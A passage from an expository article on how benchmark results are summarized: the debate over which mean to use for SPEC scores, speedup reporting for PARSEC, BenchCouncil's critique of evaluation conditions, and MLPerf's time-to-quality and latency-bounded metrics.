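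The unweighted means, 3.2 for A and 4 for B, are correct for a different workload, in which the reference machine spends equal time on each test. Running Test 1 twice and Test 2 once takes the reference machine 400 seconds, A 125 seconds and B 100 seconds, which gives those speedups.

The arithmetic mean also corresponds to a workload, but a different one for each machine. According to John, it gives the true speedup if the tested machine spends equal time on every program. For A, this means running Test 2 twice for each run of Test 1. The reference machine would need 500 seconds and A would need 100, so A scores 5. For B, it means running Test 1 twice for each run of Test 2. The reference machine would need 400 seconds and B would need 100, so B scores 4. A scores higher than B on the arithmetic mean partly because the two machines are running different workloads.

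John's own example has five programs with speedups of 2, 1, 4, 0.8 and 1.25. These five numbers fit several quite different workloads:

| Workload | Old machine | New machine | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal times on both machines | 2,000 s | 1,800 s | 1.11 |
| Equal times on the old machine | 500 s | 380 s | 1.32 |
| Equal times on the new machine | 905 s | 500 s | 1.81 |

In the workload with unequal times, the program that slowed down had taken half the time on the old machine, so the total barely improved. The geometric mean of the five speedups is 1.52, which matches none of the three results. John concludes that the geometric mean suits quantities that multiply, such as the gains of successive stages in an amplifier, but not running times, which add up.

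For two computers, one can usually find a workload on which their running times compare the same way as their geometric means. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to a textbook by Patterson and Hennessy, uses the same times as Smith's Computers 1 and 2, which have equal geometric means. They would take equally long only if Program 1 ran 100 times for each run of Program 2, when both would need 1,100 seconds. The supplement adds that for three or more computers there is generally no such workload. For example, Smith's Computer 3 has the best geometric mean but is the slowest of the three on the 100-to-1 mix, at 2,020 seconds.

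### The trouble with adding up seconds

Total time is a good measure for someone who will run exactly these programs in these proportions, but most people who read SPEC scores won't. They may never run a chess engine or a circuit-design program, and the time each one takes in the suite depends on the input SPEC happened to choose.

John raises this problem herself. The reference times for CPU2000's integer programs ranged from 1,000 to 3,000 seconds, and she asks how much thought went into them. In a plain sum, the longest program counts three times as much as the shortest. *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques* (2009) objects to the opposite mistake, counting a speedup on a three-second program as much as one on a three-day program. It rejects all three unweighted means and calls for the user, the sponsor or the research community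 to choose explicit weights.

Changing the size of a program's input can change how machines rank by total time. In Fleming and Wallace's example, X and Z each take 60 seconds in total and Y takes 90. Suppose the sponsor gives Program 1 a larger input that takes four times as long on every machine. The totals become 120 seconds for X, 120 for Y and 180 for Z, so Z drops from joint first place to last. The geometric means remain tied because all three rise by the same factor.

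Smith's formula for speeds has a similar weakness because it treats every floating-point operation as equal work. In *Geometric Mean or Median*, a message to an internet discussion group, Grassl (1992) gave the SLALOM benchmark as a counterexample. Different algorithms need different numbers of operations for the same result, so SLALOM counts how many surface patches a computer can process in one minute rather than how many operations it performs.

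Grassl, who worked for the supercomputer maker Cray Research, thought Fleming and Wallace disagreed with Smith only because they started from different assumptions. Fleming and Wallace assumed results already normalized to one machine, while Smith assumed that operations measure work. Some benchmarks fit one assumption, some the other and some neither. Grassl described the geometric mean of normalized results as measuring a distance in "performance space" between the reference machine and the tested one. That is a fair description, but a buyer can't tell from this distance how long any job will take.

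### Mashey's truce

John Mashey, who helped design the MIPS processors and co-founded SPEC, proposed a way to settle the dispute in *War of the Benchmark Means* (2004). He separated two activities that people had been confusing. In one, workload analysis, the analyst knows which programs a computer will run and how often. The owner of a large computing centre can learn this from several years of records. It then follows algebraically that a weighted arithmetic or harmonic mean gives the correct total.

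Mashey called the other activity SERPOP, short for Sample Estimation of Relative Performance of Programs. The analyst treats the programs in a suite as a sample from a much larger population and estimates how two machines compare across that population. SPEC CPU was one of Mashey's examples. Knowledge of the workload can range from almost none to nearly perfect, so many real cases lie between the two activities.

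A sample calls for statistics, and in *Summarizing Benchmarks Is No Mean Feat*, a talk at Cambridge, Mashey blamed the length of the dispute on a debate that had used algebra but neglected statistics. He argued that performance ratios roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. The natural way to average such data is to take the mean of the logarithms and convert it back:

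exp[(ln x₁ + … + ln xₙ) / n] = (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

The right-hand side is the geometric mean. Logarithms also treat gains and losses symmetrically, so "twice as fast" and "half as fast" cancel out. This matters when there is no particular reason to choose either machine as the reference.

Mashey wanted people to report a distribution rather than only a mean. For the IBM POWERstation, the six ratios run from 13.2 to 28.9, with a geometric mean of 17.2. The standard deviation of their natural logarithms is about 0.29, which corresponds to a factor of 1.33 in either direction from the mean, or a range from 12.9 to 23.0. If the ratios are lognormal, about two thirds of similar programs should fall in this range, and five of the six do. A buyer can see from the range that the machine may be anywhere from 13 to 23 times as fast as the reference on a typical program, which the mean alone doesn't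 show.

The approach depends on a good sample. Mashey asked for representative programs and inputs, repeatable measurements and samples that aren't too small. SPEC's committees pick programs by judgement and need code that runs on many kinds of machine, so a suite is hardly a random sample. Its standard deviation describes the spread within the suite well enough but is a less reliable guide to programs outside it.

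Iqbal and John (2010), in *Confusion by All Means*, tested the lognormal assumption on SPEC CPU2006 results from more than 2,000 machines. They ran three statistical tests on each machine's ratios. By the Shapiro-Wilk test, which they describe as the most reliable for small samples, the results break down as follows:

| | Integer suite | Floating-point suite |
|---|---|---|
| Machines tested | 2,125 | 2,066 |
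| Consistent with a normal distribution | 362 | 696 |
| Consistent with a lognormal distribution | 526 | 1,169 |
| Consistent with neither | 1,587 | 882 |

A machine can be consistent with both distributions. The lognormal model did better than the normal one but failed for three quarters of the machines on the integer suite. One program, libquantum, which simulates a quantum computer, caused almost all of these failures. Compiler makers had found a way to split its work automatically among many processor cores, and the ten machines with the highest integer scores all had ratios above 600 on it. When Iqbal and John removed libquantum, and two similar programs from the floating-point suite, more than 90% of the machines passed. This supports Mashey's model, though with about a dozen ratios per machine these tests can detect only large departures from it.

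The case also shows how much one program can raise a geometric mean. If a machine has a ratio of 30 on all twelve programs of a suite and a new compiler raises one ratio to 600, the geometric mean rises from 30 to 38.5, the harmonic mean to 32.6 and the arithmetic mean to 77.5. Iqbal and John suggest publishing the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, as a warning. It averaged 0.41 on machines with lognormal integer results and 1.57 on the rest.

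### How often the choice matters

In 2006 Citron, Hurani and Gnadrey asked in the title of a paper whether the choice between the harmonic and the geometric mean really matters. According to Nematallah's *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026), they thought it didn't, because they assumed that all the means come out about the same.

For many machines they do. If a machine's ratios are lognormal and s is the standard deviation of their natural logarithms, then

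arithmetic mean ≈ geometric mean × exp(s²/2)

harmonic mean ≈ geometric mean / exp(s²/2)

With the POWERstation's 0.29, these formulas give 18.0 and 16.5. The exact values are 17.9 and 16.7, so all three means lie within about 7% of each other. Two machines with the same spread have the same relative scores under every mean, because the extra factor is the same for both. The choice of mean matters when one machine's results are much more uneven than the other's and their overall scores are close.

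*Evaluación y modelado del rendimiento de los sistemas informáticos* (2025), a Spanish text on computer performance, has an example with twelve programs:

| | More even computer | Less even computer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the ratios | 9.74 | 10.19 |
| Geometric mean of the ratios | 9.60 | 9.59 |
| Harmonic mean of the ratios | 9.45 | 8.94 |
| Total time | 2,010.3 s | 2,166.1 s |

The two computers have the same geometric mean score. The one with less even scores has a 5% higher arithmetic mean and a 5% lower harmonic mean, and it takes nearly 8% longer to run all twelve programs.

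Larger gaps occur among real servers. Nematallah compared the arithmetic and harmonic means of SPECrate results for more than 9,000 machines. The two means are strongly correlated overall, which supports Citron and colleagues, but they can differ considerably in how they compare individual pairs of machines. A Supermicro server has a slightly higher arithmetic mean than an NEC server, while the NEC server's harmonic mean is 19% higher. If their ratios are roughly lognormal, the NEC server should be about 9% ahead on the geometric mean. Buyers usually compare machines of similar speed, where the choice of mean is most likely to matter.

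### Equal work or equal time

In *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup* (2024), Lieven Eeckhout, a computer architect at Ghent University, proposed replacing the geometric mean with a harmonic mean based on either equal work or equal time. Equal work means that every program executes the same number of instructions, and equal time means that every program takes equally long on the baseline machine. Both draw on the reasoning of Smith and John, and each describes a workload that someone could run.

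They can give very different answers, as an example from Nematallah shows. A processor completes 1 instruction per clock cycle on a fast program and 0.2 on a slow one. Its designers can double the speed of either program:

| Instructions per cycle | Before | Fast program doubled | Slow program doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Geometric mean | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
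| Harmonic mean | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The harmonic mean of these figures is the equal-work measure, which assumes that both programs execute the same number of instructions. In that case the slow program takes five sixths of the time, so doubling its speed makes the whole workload 1.71 times as fast, while doubling the fast program's speed makes it only 1.09 times as fast. If the programs instead take equal time on the old processor, doubling either program's speed makes the workload 1.33 times as fast. The geometric mean rises by a factor of 1.41 whichever program's speed is doubled.

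Equal-time scores also depend on the baseline. With the original reference machine, A and B have harmonic means of 3.2 and 4. With the reference machine that needs 100 and 50 seconds, they have 2 and 1.6, so A moves ahead. Fleming and Wallace found the same defect in the arithmetic mean. The problem is minor for a designer who compares a new processor with the one it will replace, because the old processor is the obvious baseline, but it is more serious for a public list of machines from many makers. The equal-work version avoids the problem but requires comparable instruction counts, and processors with different instruction sets may need different numbers of instructions for the same program.

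People who compare software face the same choice of baseline. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) uses the geometric mean to compare alternative fixes to a program because none of them is the natural baseline. It notes that studies with a fixed expert solution as the baseline usually use the harmonic mean.

### Relative and absolute gains

Nematallah, a doctoral student at Uppsala University, wanted to settle the matter "once and for all" by starting from what the user wants to improve. If equal percentage gains matter equally on every program, the geometric mean is right. If equal absolute gains matter equally, the arithmetic mean is right when the measured quantity is directly proportional to the one the user cares about, and the harmonic mean is right when it is inversely proportional, both with suitable weights.

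For example, when engineers simulate a few sections of one long program to estimate its total running time, a second saved counts the same in every section. Time is inversely proportional to instructions per cycle, so they need a weighted harmonic mean of that rate. SPEC's programs, however, are separate applications. On the Supermicro server the Perl interpreter takes 503 seconds and the video encoder 113, but Nematallah sees no reason to treat Perl as 4.5 times as important. He therefore agrees with SPEC on using the geometric mean, though he considers its reference machine unnecessary.

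He accuses Smith and Eeckhout of assuming that the programs run one after another. This is only partly fair. Smith stated his premise openly, and it requires a second saved on one program to be worth as much as a second saved on another. It doesn't require the programs to run in sequence. For example, a company that rents computers by the hour can add up the cost of jobs that run on different machines on different days.

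Nematallah also objects to Mashey's statistics. He argues that people comparing two machines on the same tests want a ranking, not an estimate of a typical value, so it does not matter whether the ratios are lognormal. For instance, the running times of a program's sections might be lognormal, but the best machine would still be the one with the shortest total. The objection holds as long as the suite contains everything the user cares about. The distribution does matter for Mashey's purpose, which was to draw conclusions about programs outside the suite.

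The geometric mean has a drawback when developers use a score to decide what to work on. In *Iterating SunSpider*, a message about Apple's web browser tests, Stachowiak (2009) discussed a test of regular expressions, which are used to search text. With a geometric mean, making them faster raises the score just as much however little time they take. In a suite of twenty tests, making them four times as fast raises the score by 7%. If they take up 1% of the total running time, the same speedup cuts that total by only 0.75%. With a score based on total time, developers gain more by working on whatever is currently slow.

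Treating equal percentage gains alike is also not entirely neutral. It gives each program the same weight, so the sponsor decides how much each kind of work counts by choosing the programs. If a suite has one compiler and the sponsor adds a second that behaves the same way, improvements to compiling count twice.

### Known and unknown workloads

When the workload is known, little disagreement remains. Smith, John, Mashey and Nematallah all recommend weights that reproduce the total time, and Fleming and Wallace also accepted sums of raw times. Their three processors show that the workload determines which one is fastest. If p is the share of runs that go to Program 1, the average time per run is 40 − 20p seconds on X, 80 − 70p on Y and 20 + 20p on Z. Z is the fastest if Program 1 makes up less than half of the runs, X if it makes up between half and four fifths, and Y if it makes up more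 than that. Smith's weight of 0.6 falls in the middle range, so X was the fastest in his version.

The two sides disagree about what to do when nobody knows p. Smith's successors would still choose a value, perhaps equal work or equal time, because the score then predicts a running time for a workload that everyone can inspect and criticize. With equal numbers of runs, X and Z tie and Y comes last. Mashey would not choose one and would treat the two programs as a very small sample of what people run. The geometric mean then gives a three-way tie, although no value of p makes all three machines equally fast.

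## PARSEC and SPEC CPU on the same processor

The dispute over which mean to use matters only for suites that merge their results into one score. PARSEC has no official overall score and no reference machine, although people often group it with SPEC CPU as if it had both. For example, *Inference of Component Effect on System Performance* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the two suites together and describes the usual approach as merging results into one figure such as the SPEC score.

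PARSEC stands for Princeton Application Repository for Shared-Memory Computers. Princeton University and Intel developed the suite for research on multicore chips, whose cores share one memory. Bienia, Kumar and colleagues (2008), in *The PARSEC Benchmark Suite*, argued that existing suites were unsuitable for this research. SPEC CPU2006 programs ran on a single core, and SPLASH-2, the most popular parallel suite, focused heavily on scientific computing and graphics. PARSEC began with 12 programs and now has 13, all of which can divide their work among threads. They include an option-pricing program, a video encoder, an image search engine and a simulation of a human face. Bienia (2011), in *Benchmarking Modern Multiprocessors*, found that at the leading computer architecture conferences, 36% of the papers evaluating shared-memory multiprocessors used PARSEC by early 2010.

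### Six input sets and a region of interest

Chip designers often test an idea on a simulator before any hardware exists, and simulators are many orders of magnitude slower than real machines. PARSEC therefore supplies each program with six input sets. The time budgets below are for one thread on a real machine. The last column gives the number of financial options that one of the programs, blackscholes, prices.

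| Input set | Purpose | Time budget | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| test | Checking that the program runs | none | 1 |
| simdev | Developing simulators | none | 16 |
| simsmall | Simulation | 1 s | 4,096 |
| simmedium | Simulation | 4 s | 16,384 |
| simlarge | Simulation | 15 s | 65,536 |
| native | Real machines | 15 min | 10,000,000 |

A smaller input shortens the main calculation but often not the start-up work. The face simulation, for instance, has to load the same face whether it animates 100 frames or one. To keep start-up from distorting the results, the developers marked a region of interest in each program, which covers the parallel calculation and leaves out the start and the end. The program calls one function when it enters the region and another when it leaves, and PARSEC's software measures the time in between. PARSEC's README suggests using this time instead of the total running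 time for analysis and comparisons.

The README also mentions a 3.0 GHz Pentium 4, which is the closest PARSEC comes to a reference machine. That machine takes about 10 to 30 minutes to run a program with the native input. These times are only a rough guide to how long users will have to wait, and PARSEC has no formula that divides by them.

Bienia attributes PARSEC's lack of a score to its purpose. Bao, Bienia and Li state that purpose in *The PARSEC Benchmark Suite Tutorial*: "Our goal is insight, not numbers". Bienia calls PARSEC a toolbox, and he calls suites such as SPEC's "scoring systems", which standardize how people compile and run the programs so that results are comparable. PARSEC's users can choose the compiler, the input and often the threading library to suit their experiment.

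### What researchers report instead

Without a reference machine, researchers have to choose their own baseline. Those who propose a change to a processor can compare the new design with the unchanged one. Those who study how well programs use many cores usually compare several threads with one:

speedup = time with one thread / time with several threads

Southern and Renau, in *Analysis of PARSEC Workload Scalability*, measured speedups on three computers, which could run 8, 32 and 48 threads at once. They repeated every measurement at least ten times and continued until the 95% confidence interval was within 5% of the mean. Each speedup compares two run times from the same computer with the same input.

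Southern and Renau's results depended heavily on which part of the program they timed. On the 48-core computer, blackscholes reached a speedup of 43 in the region of interest but less than 9 over the whole program. With one thread, the program spends 89% of its time in the region. By Amdahl's law, the other 11% limits the overall speedup to 1 / 0.11 = 9.1. The image-rendering program spends only 70% of its time in the region, so the same calculation gives a limit of 3.3. They measured an overall speedup of about 3.5.

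The input matters too. With the native input, the clustering program streamcluster gained at least a little from extra threads. With simsmall, 48 threads took far longer than one, 68 times as long according to one passage in the paper and 100 times according to another. Even simlarge, the largest of the simulation inputs, gave speedups that differed from the native ones by 49% on average in the region of interest. (The average is a geometric mean, which was Southern and Renau's choice, since PARSEC doesn't prescribe one.)

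The terms "one thread" and "eight threads" need definitions. The baseline for a speedup can be the parallel program running on one thread or a separate serial version without the overhead of managing threads. If the serial version takes 95 seconds and the parallel program takes 100 seconds on one thread and 20 on eight, the speedup is 4.75 over the serial version and 5 over the parallel program on one thread. A program may also start a different number of threads than the user requests. The image search engine starts 3 + 4n threads when the user asks for n, so a request for eight produces 35.

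Some published speedups are calculated from instruction counts instead of run times. Bienia and colleagues counted the instructions in the serial and parallel parts of each program and calculated the highest speedup those counts allowed on up to 16 cores. They left out the time threads spend waiting for each other. Most of their paper is about other quantities, such as how often the processor fails to find data in its cache and how many bytes it moves per instruction. Two papers can therefore both present "PARSEC results" with no base quantity in common.

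### A SPECrate score and a PARSEC speedup

This invented example compares a PARSEC speedup with a SPECrate score. Two computers have the same memory and eight cores each, but one has fast cores and the other has slow cores. To simplify the arithmetic, each suite has one program. The SPEC program has a reference time of 600 seconds. The PARSEC program has a calculation that threads can share equally, plus 40 seconds of waiting for memory, which neither faster cores nor extra threads can shorten.

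| | Fast-core chip | Slow-core chip |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC program, eight copies | 240 s | 480 s |
| SPECrate ratio | 8 × 600 / 240 = 20 | 8 × 600 / 480 = 10 |
| PARSEC program, one thread | 320 + 40 = 360 s | 960 + 40 = 1,000 s |
| PARSEC program, eight threads | 320 / 8 + 40 = 80 s | 960 / 8 + 40 = 160 s |
| PARSEC speedup | 360 / 80 = 4.5 | 1,000 / 160 = 6.25 |

The slow-core chip has the better speedup, although it takes twice as long to finish the PARSEC program and has half the SPECrate ratio. Speedup compares a chip's performance with that of one of its own cores, so slow cores set a lower baseline. The 40 seconds of waiting also make up half of the fast-core chip's eight-thread time but only a quarter of the slow-core chip's, because the fast cores finish the calculation sooner.

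No formula can convert one of these results into the other, because computers with the same PARSEC speedup can have different SPECrate ratios. Suppose a new computer's chip and memory do everything twice as fast as the fast-core computer's. The eight SPEC copies take 120 seconds, so the SPECrate ratio rises from 20 to 40. The PARSEC times fall to 180 and 40 seconds, so the speedup is still 4.5.

Improving a chip can also lower its speedup. Many processors raise the clock speed of one core while the others are idle. If the fast-core chip had this feature and ran the single thread in 300 seconds instead of 360, its speedup would fall to 300 / 80 = 3.75. Its SPECrate ratio would stay at 20 because the eight-copy run wouldn't change.

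The SPECrate ratio uses the reference machine's time as its baseline, while the speedup uses the tested chip's own one-thread time. The baselines would differ even if both suites used the same program. Comparing the two chips with PARSEC requires the eight-thread times themselves, 80 and 160 seconds, for the same program, input and region.

### BenchCouncil's equivalent conditions

Even times in seconds can mislead if the two computers differ in more than their processors. BenchCouncil, the International Open Benchmark Council, criticizes SPEC CPU on these grounds. Its researchers, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, apply "evaluatology", the general theory of evaluation that Zhan and colleagues set out in 2024.

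In *Achieving Consistent and Comparable CPU Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) contrast processor tests with drug trials. A drug and a patient exist independently of each other, but a processor can't run a program without memory, an operating system and other components, so testers can only measure a whole system. Wang and colleagues call everything except the processor the evaluation condition. They argue that a difference between two results is due to the processors only if both were tested under equivalent conditions.

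They don't recommend choosing one condition and keeping to it, since the result might be peculiar to that choice. Instead, the tester defines a large set of realistic conditions, runs both processors under each condition sampled from it, and averages the differences:

effect = average over conditions x of [performance of processor 1 under x − performance of processor 2 under x]

In their 2026 experiments they use the geometric mean of the ratios instead of the average difference.

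Results measured under equivalent conditions may still not be comparable. The fast-core and slow-core computers had the same memory, but even with the same compiler and operating system, the slower chip would have ranked first by speedup.

### One processor under many settings

To show how much the conditions matter, Wang and colleagues collected SPEC CPU 2017 results in 2026 for one processor model, the Intel Xeon Gold 5120T. The systems differed in several ways:

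- three compilers (GCC, Clang and Intel's own)
- Linux kernels from version 3.10 to 6.5
- between 64 and 768 gibibytes of memory
- different disks, and different rules for placing data in the memory attached to each of the two processors

The 2024 paper had reported a similar experiment with 16 configurations. Both papers give one percentage for each of SPEC's four suites:

| Suite | Spread in 2024 | Spread in 2026 | Highest score / lowest score in 2026 |
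|---|---|---|---|
| SPECrate floating point | 43.22% | 84.54% | 1.85 |
| SPECrate integer | 58.01% | 88.13% | 1.88 |
| SPECspeed floating point | 71.63% | 119.27% | 2.19 |
| SPECspeed integer | 141.66% | 144.46% | 2.44 |

The last column assumes that each percentage is the gap between the highest and lowest scores divided by the lowest. The 2026 paper gives no formula, and the choice of divisor makes a large difference. If Wang and colleagues instead divided by the midpoint between the two scores, a spread of 144.46% would mean that the highest score was 6.2 times the lowest.

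The range from 84.54% to 144.46% covers four separate spreads, each of which depends on the most extreme systems in the collection, so it is not a margin of error for a SPEC score. Adding more configurations can widen such a spread but not narrow it, so it doesn't show how far apart two typical systems would be. For individual programs, the spread ran from 12.16% for the least affected to 436.80% for the most affected.

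The data also mix BenchCouncil's own runs with official results from SPEC's website. Vendors tune their systems carefully before submitting official results, so part of the spread is probably the difference between tuned and ordinary systems. The paper doesn't report how much of it comes from the compiler and how much from the memory, kernel or disk.

Wang and colleagues then compared the Xeon with the Kunpeng 920, an Arm processor, and calculated how much each factor contributed to the variation in the scores:

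| Factor | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Program | 78.57% |
| Processor | 0.09% |
| Combination of processor and program | 8.14% |
| Uncontrolled settings and other errors | 13.19% |

The processor's share was too small to be statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that the uncontrolled settings had completely hidden its effect, but the processors may instead have been nearly equal on average. The combination of processor and program had a significant effect, which means that each processor did relatively well on different programs. Two such processors can have nearly equal averages even if the measurements are perfect.

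### Compiler flags and the order of two processors

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the computers fixed and changed the compiler flags and input data. They compiled the floating-point SPECspeed programs using GCC with -O1, -O2 and -O3, in increasing order of optimization. SPEC supplies a small "test" input and a full-sized "ref" input, which is used for scores. Wang and colleagues also made slightly altered versions of both. The table gives the Xeon's performance divided by the Kunpeng's, so a ratio above 1 means the Xeon performed better.

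| Input | -O1 | -O2 | -O3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ref | 0.93 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| ref, altered | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| test | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| test, altered | 0.84 | 0.86 | 1.14 |

With the ref input, the Kunpeng leads by 7% at -O1, while the Xeon leads by 4% at -O2 and 2% at -O3. The order reverses, but the two systems are close, and a vendor is unlikely to submit a result compiled with -O1. The differences are larger with the test inputs, which SPEC doesn't use for scores. Those results support a separate criticism, that a program's input can favour one processor over another.

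Wang and colleagues next averaged over many more conditions, using ten inputs and 60 thread counts for each program. The ratio then varied much less across the three flags, at 0.82, 0.85 and 0.83. By this measure the Kunpeng is about 20% faster, whereas the Xeon is slightly faster under the usual SPEC settings.

The researchers repeated the test with ten small programs they chose themselves, including encryption, sorting and matrix multiplication. This time the ratios were 1.15, 1.16 and 1.17, which put the Xeon clearly ahead. Averaging over many conditions removed most of the effect of the compiler flags, but the order of the processors still depended on which programs the researchers chose.

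The comparison also does not meet BenchCouncil's own standard. The Xeon systems ran Ubuntu 20.04 with Linux kernel 5.4, while the Kunpeng ran Ubuntu 22.04 with kernel 6.5. Wang and colleagues count the operating system among the components that affect performance, so it may account for some of the difference.

### Hyper-Threading and the choice of conditions

Their main case study avoids this problem because it compares two Xeon systems with the same hardware and software. Hyper-Threading, an Intel feature that lets each core work on two threads at once, is on in one system and off in the other. Each system has 28 cores, so it can run 56 threads at once with Hyper-Threading and 28 without.

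For the SPEC method, Wang and colleagues ran 56 threads on the first system and 28 on the second. The performance ratio was 0.90, which suggests Hyper-Threading makes the system 10% slower. One passage in the paper gives the loss as 0.06%, which doesn't match this ratio. They then tested both systems under 18,000 conditions, combining ten programs, ten inputs, three compiler flags and 60 thread counts between 1 and 64. The average ratio was 1.018, a gain of about 2%.

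The results for different thread counts explain the disagreement:

| Threads | Effect of Hyper-Threading |
|---|---|
| 1 to 28 | 6.5% to 13.5% slower |
| 29 to 56 | 8.6% to 21.6% faster |
| More than 56 | less than 2.5% either way |

This information is more useful than the average to anyone deciding whether to switch the feature on. The average of 1.018, which Wang and colleagues treat as the true effect, applies to someone equally likely to run any of the 60 thread counts. A user who never runs more than 28 threads should expect a loss, and one who always runs 40 should expect a gain. The choice of thread counts matters here in the same way as the choice of workload does in the dispute over means.

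The comparison is also unfair to SPEC, which lets the tester choose the number of threads. Wang and colleagues write that SPEC's rules fix this number at the most the hardware can run at once, but a tester could have tried 28 threads on both systems and submitted the better result.

The sampling method works well. Testing all 18,000 conditions on both systems takes 36,000 runs, so Wang and colleagues simulated smaller experiments. Each one draws conditions at random, includes every program and runs each chosen condition on both systems. With 110 configurations, 99% of the simulated experiments produced a confidence interval containing 1.018. A randomized trial, which assigns different conditions to the two systems, needed about 14,000. Pairing is more efficient because the effect of a slow program or a large input is similar on both systems and mostly cancels out. SPEC's fixed settings had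 an accuracy of 0% in the same test, but this means little because the test defines BenchCouncil's own average as the correct answer.

### What SPEC sets out to measure

SPEC can reply that it never meant to isolate the processor from the rest of the system, and that it requires testers to disclose the settings behind every published result. Wang and colleagues accepted part of this in 2024, writing that SPEC evaluates several components together. If one Xeon system scores twice as high as another because it has a better compiler and more memory, the scores correctly reflect a difference between the systems, but it would be a mistake to attribute all of that difference to the chip.

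Identical settings don't always make a comparison fairer. A shared compiler may produce better code for one kind of processor than for another, and a buyer who will use each vendor's best compiler wants to know how the tuned systems compare. A chip designer testing a new feature has more use for BenchCouncil's approach, because everything except the feature should stay the same. Readers of SPEC's published results can approximate this by comparing two systems with the same compiler, operating system and memory but different processors.

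BenchCouncil also has an interest in the outcome because it is a benchmark sponsor itself. The 2026 paper introduces its CPUOracle suite, which combines the 43 programs of SPEC CPU 2017 with the ten small ones and offers at least 30 inputs for each SPEC program. This doesn't invalidate the measurements, but it is a reason to read the conclusions carefully. The paper calls the Hyper-Threading result a "catastrophic failure" of traditional benchmarking, which is a strong term for a 10% loss at one pair of thread counts. (SPEC, with vendors among its members, has interests of its own.)

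PARSEC has no disclosure rule like SPEC's. Its tools record the compiler and its version, but each author decides what to publish. Southern and Renau ask authors to state at least which input they used and whether they timed the whole program or only the region of interest. Without these details, a reported speedup of about 8 for blackscholes could come from eight threads in the region of interest or from 48 threads over the whole program.

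## MLPerf: machine learning hardware without an overall score

Like PARSEC, MLPerf has no overall score. It gives a separate result for every task, whereas SPEC combines each suite's results into one geometric mean. In other respects MLPerf is closer to SPEC CPU than to PARSEC, because rival chip makers compete on it and its sponsor, MLCommons, reviews and publishes the official results.

MLPerf includes several suites. MLPerf Training measures how quickly a computer can train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using example data until it performs well. MLPerf Inference measures how quickly a computer can run a finished model, such as to answer users' questions. The computer may be one server or a data centre with thousands of GPUs (chips first designed for graphics) or TPUs (Google's machine learning chips).

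### Time to a quality target

The base quantity in training is the time a system needs to reach a set quality target, a choice that *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains. In v0.5, the first version, the image task was to train the ResNet-50 network on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs until its top-1 accuracy reached 74.9%.

Several earlier benchmarks measured images or other items processed per second, which is easier because nobody has to finish the training. But a system can process images faster and still need more of them. Training software works through the data in groups called minibatches and adjusts the model after each one. Large systems need large minibatches to keep all their chips busy, and the model may then need more passes through the data. According to Mattson and colleagues, ResNet-50 needed about 64 passes with minibatches of about 4,000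 images, but could need more than 80 with 16,000. The speeds in this example are invented:

| | Smaller minibatches | Larger minibatches |
|---|---|---|
| Images per second | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Passes through the data | 64 | 80 |
| Images processed | 81.9 million | 102.4 million |
| Time to reach the target | 8,192 s | 8,533 s |

The second system is 20% faster in images per second but takes 4% longer to produce a usable model. Rounding numbers more coarsely can have a similar effect. It speeds up every step, but the loss of accuracy may appear only after tens of passes, and models trained in some number formats never reach full accuracy.

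Training also involves chance, since the model starts from random values and sees the data in random order. Under the original rules, testers ran image tasks five times and other tasks ten times, dropped the fastest and slowest runs and took the arithmetic mean of the rest. Runs of 50, 52, 53, 54 and 61 minutes would give a result of 53 minutes. According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page, the remaining uncertainty is very roughly ±2.5% for image tasks and ±5% for others. To correct for luck, MLCommons also adjusts the result to the expected number of passes if a system reaches the target in fewer passes than the reference program needs with the same settings.

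Timing starts when the system first accesses the data. The original rules excluded starting up the machine, a one-time conversion of the data and up to 20 minutes of preparing the model. Mattson and colleagues argued that these delays hardly matter because industrial training runs last so long. They matter more if a published time is taken as the full duration of a run. In v6.0 (June 2026), NVIDIA reported a best time of 0.4 minutes for adapting the language model Llama 2 70B, so a 20-minute preparation would take fifty times as long as the training.

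Training times are also hard to compare across versions because MLPerf changes the targets. Between v0.5 and v0.6, the ResNet-50 accuracy target rose from 74.9% to 75.9%. Within a version, the Closed division requires entrants to train mathematically equivalent models, while the Open division lets them change the model and the training method.

### Speed under a waiting limit

Inference needs more than one base quantity because users differ in how long they can wait. MLPerf Inference therefore has several scenarios:

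| Scenario | How the work arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stream | One item at a time | Latency that 90% of queries stay within |
| Multi-stream | Eight items at a time | Latency that 99% of queries stay within |
| Server | Separate requests, as from many users | Throughput within a latency limit |
| Offline | All at once | Throughput |

Latency is the time from a request to its answer, and throughput is the amount of work per second. *Performance Characterization of using Quantization for DNN Inference on Edge Devices* (2023) gives the single-stream, multi-stream and offline measures.

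Chips work most efficiently on large batches, but a request has to wait for its batch to fill. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) found that five systems running a translation model lost 39% to 55% of their offline throughput in the server scenario. It concluded that results without a latency limit have little bearing on performance with one.

The gap can be larger for today's language models. NVIDIA reported these results for v6.0 in April 2026, in tokens (words or pieces of words) per second:

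| Scenario | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 2,494,310 | 1,046,150 |
| Server | 1,555,110 | 1,096,770 |
| Interactive | 250,634 | 677,199 |

The interactive scenario requires faster responses than the server scenario. DeepSeek-R1 produces 2.4 times as many tokens as GPT-OSS-120B offline but only 37% as many in the interactive scenario. (GPT-OSS-120B's server result is slightly above its offline result, which a latency limit can't explain. NVIDIA's table draws on several entries, so the systems may differ.) Other tasks in the same round have results in samples per second, and a video generator has a result in seconds, where lower is better.

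### The P100 reference of 2018

MLPerf did have a reference machine at first. The announcement of the v0.5 results in December 2018, on the website of MLCommons, explains that the organizers normalized the times to those of unoptimized reference programs on a single NVIDIA P100, a GPU from the company's Pascal generation. The scores were therefore speedups:

v0.5 score = time of the reference program on one P100 / time of the tested system

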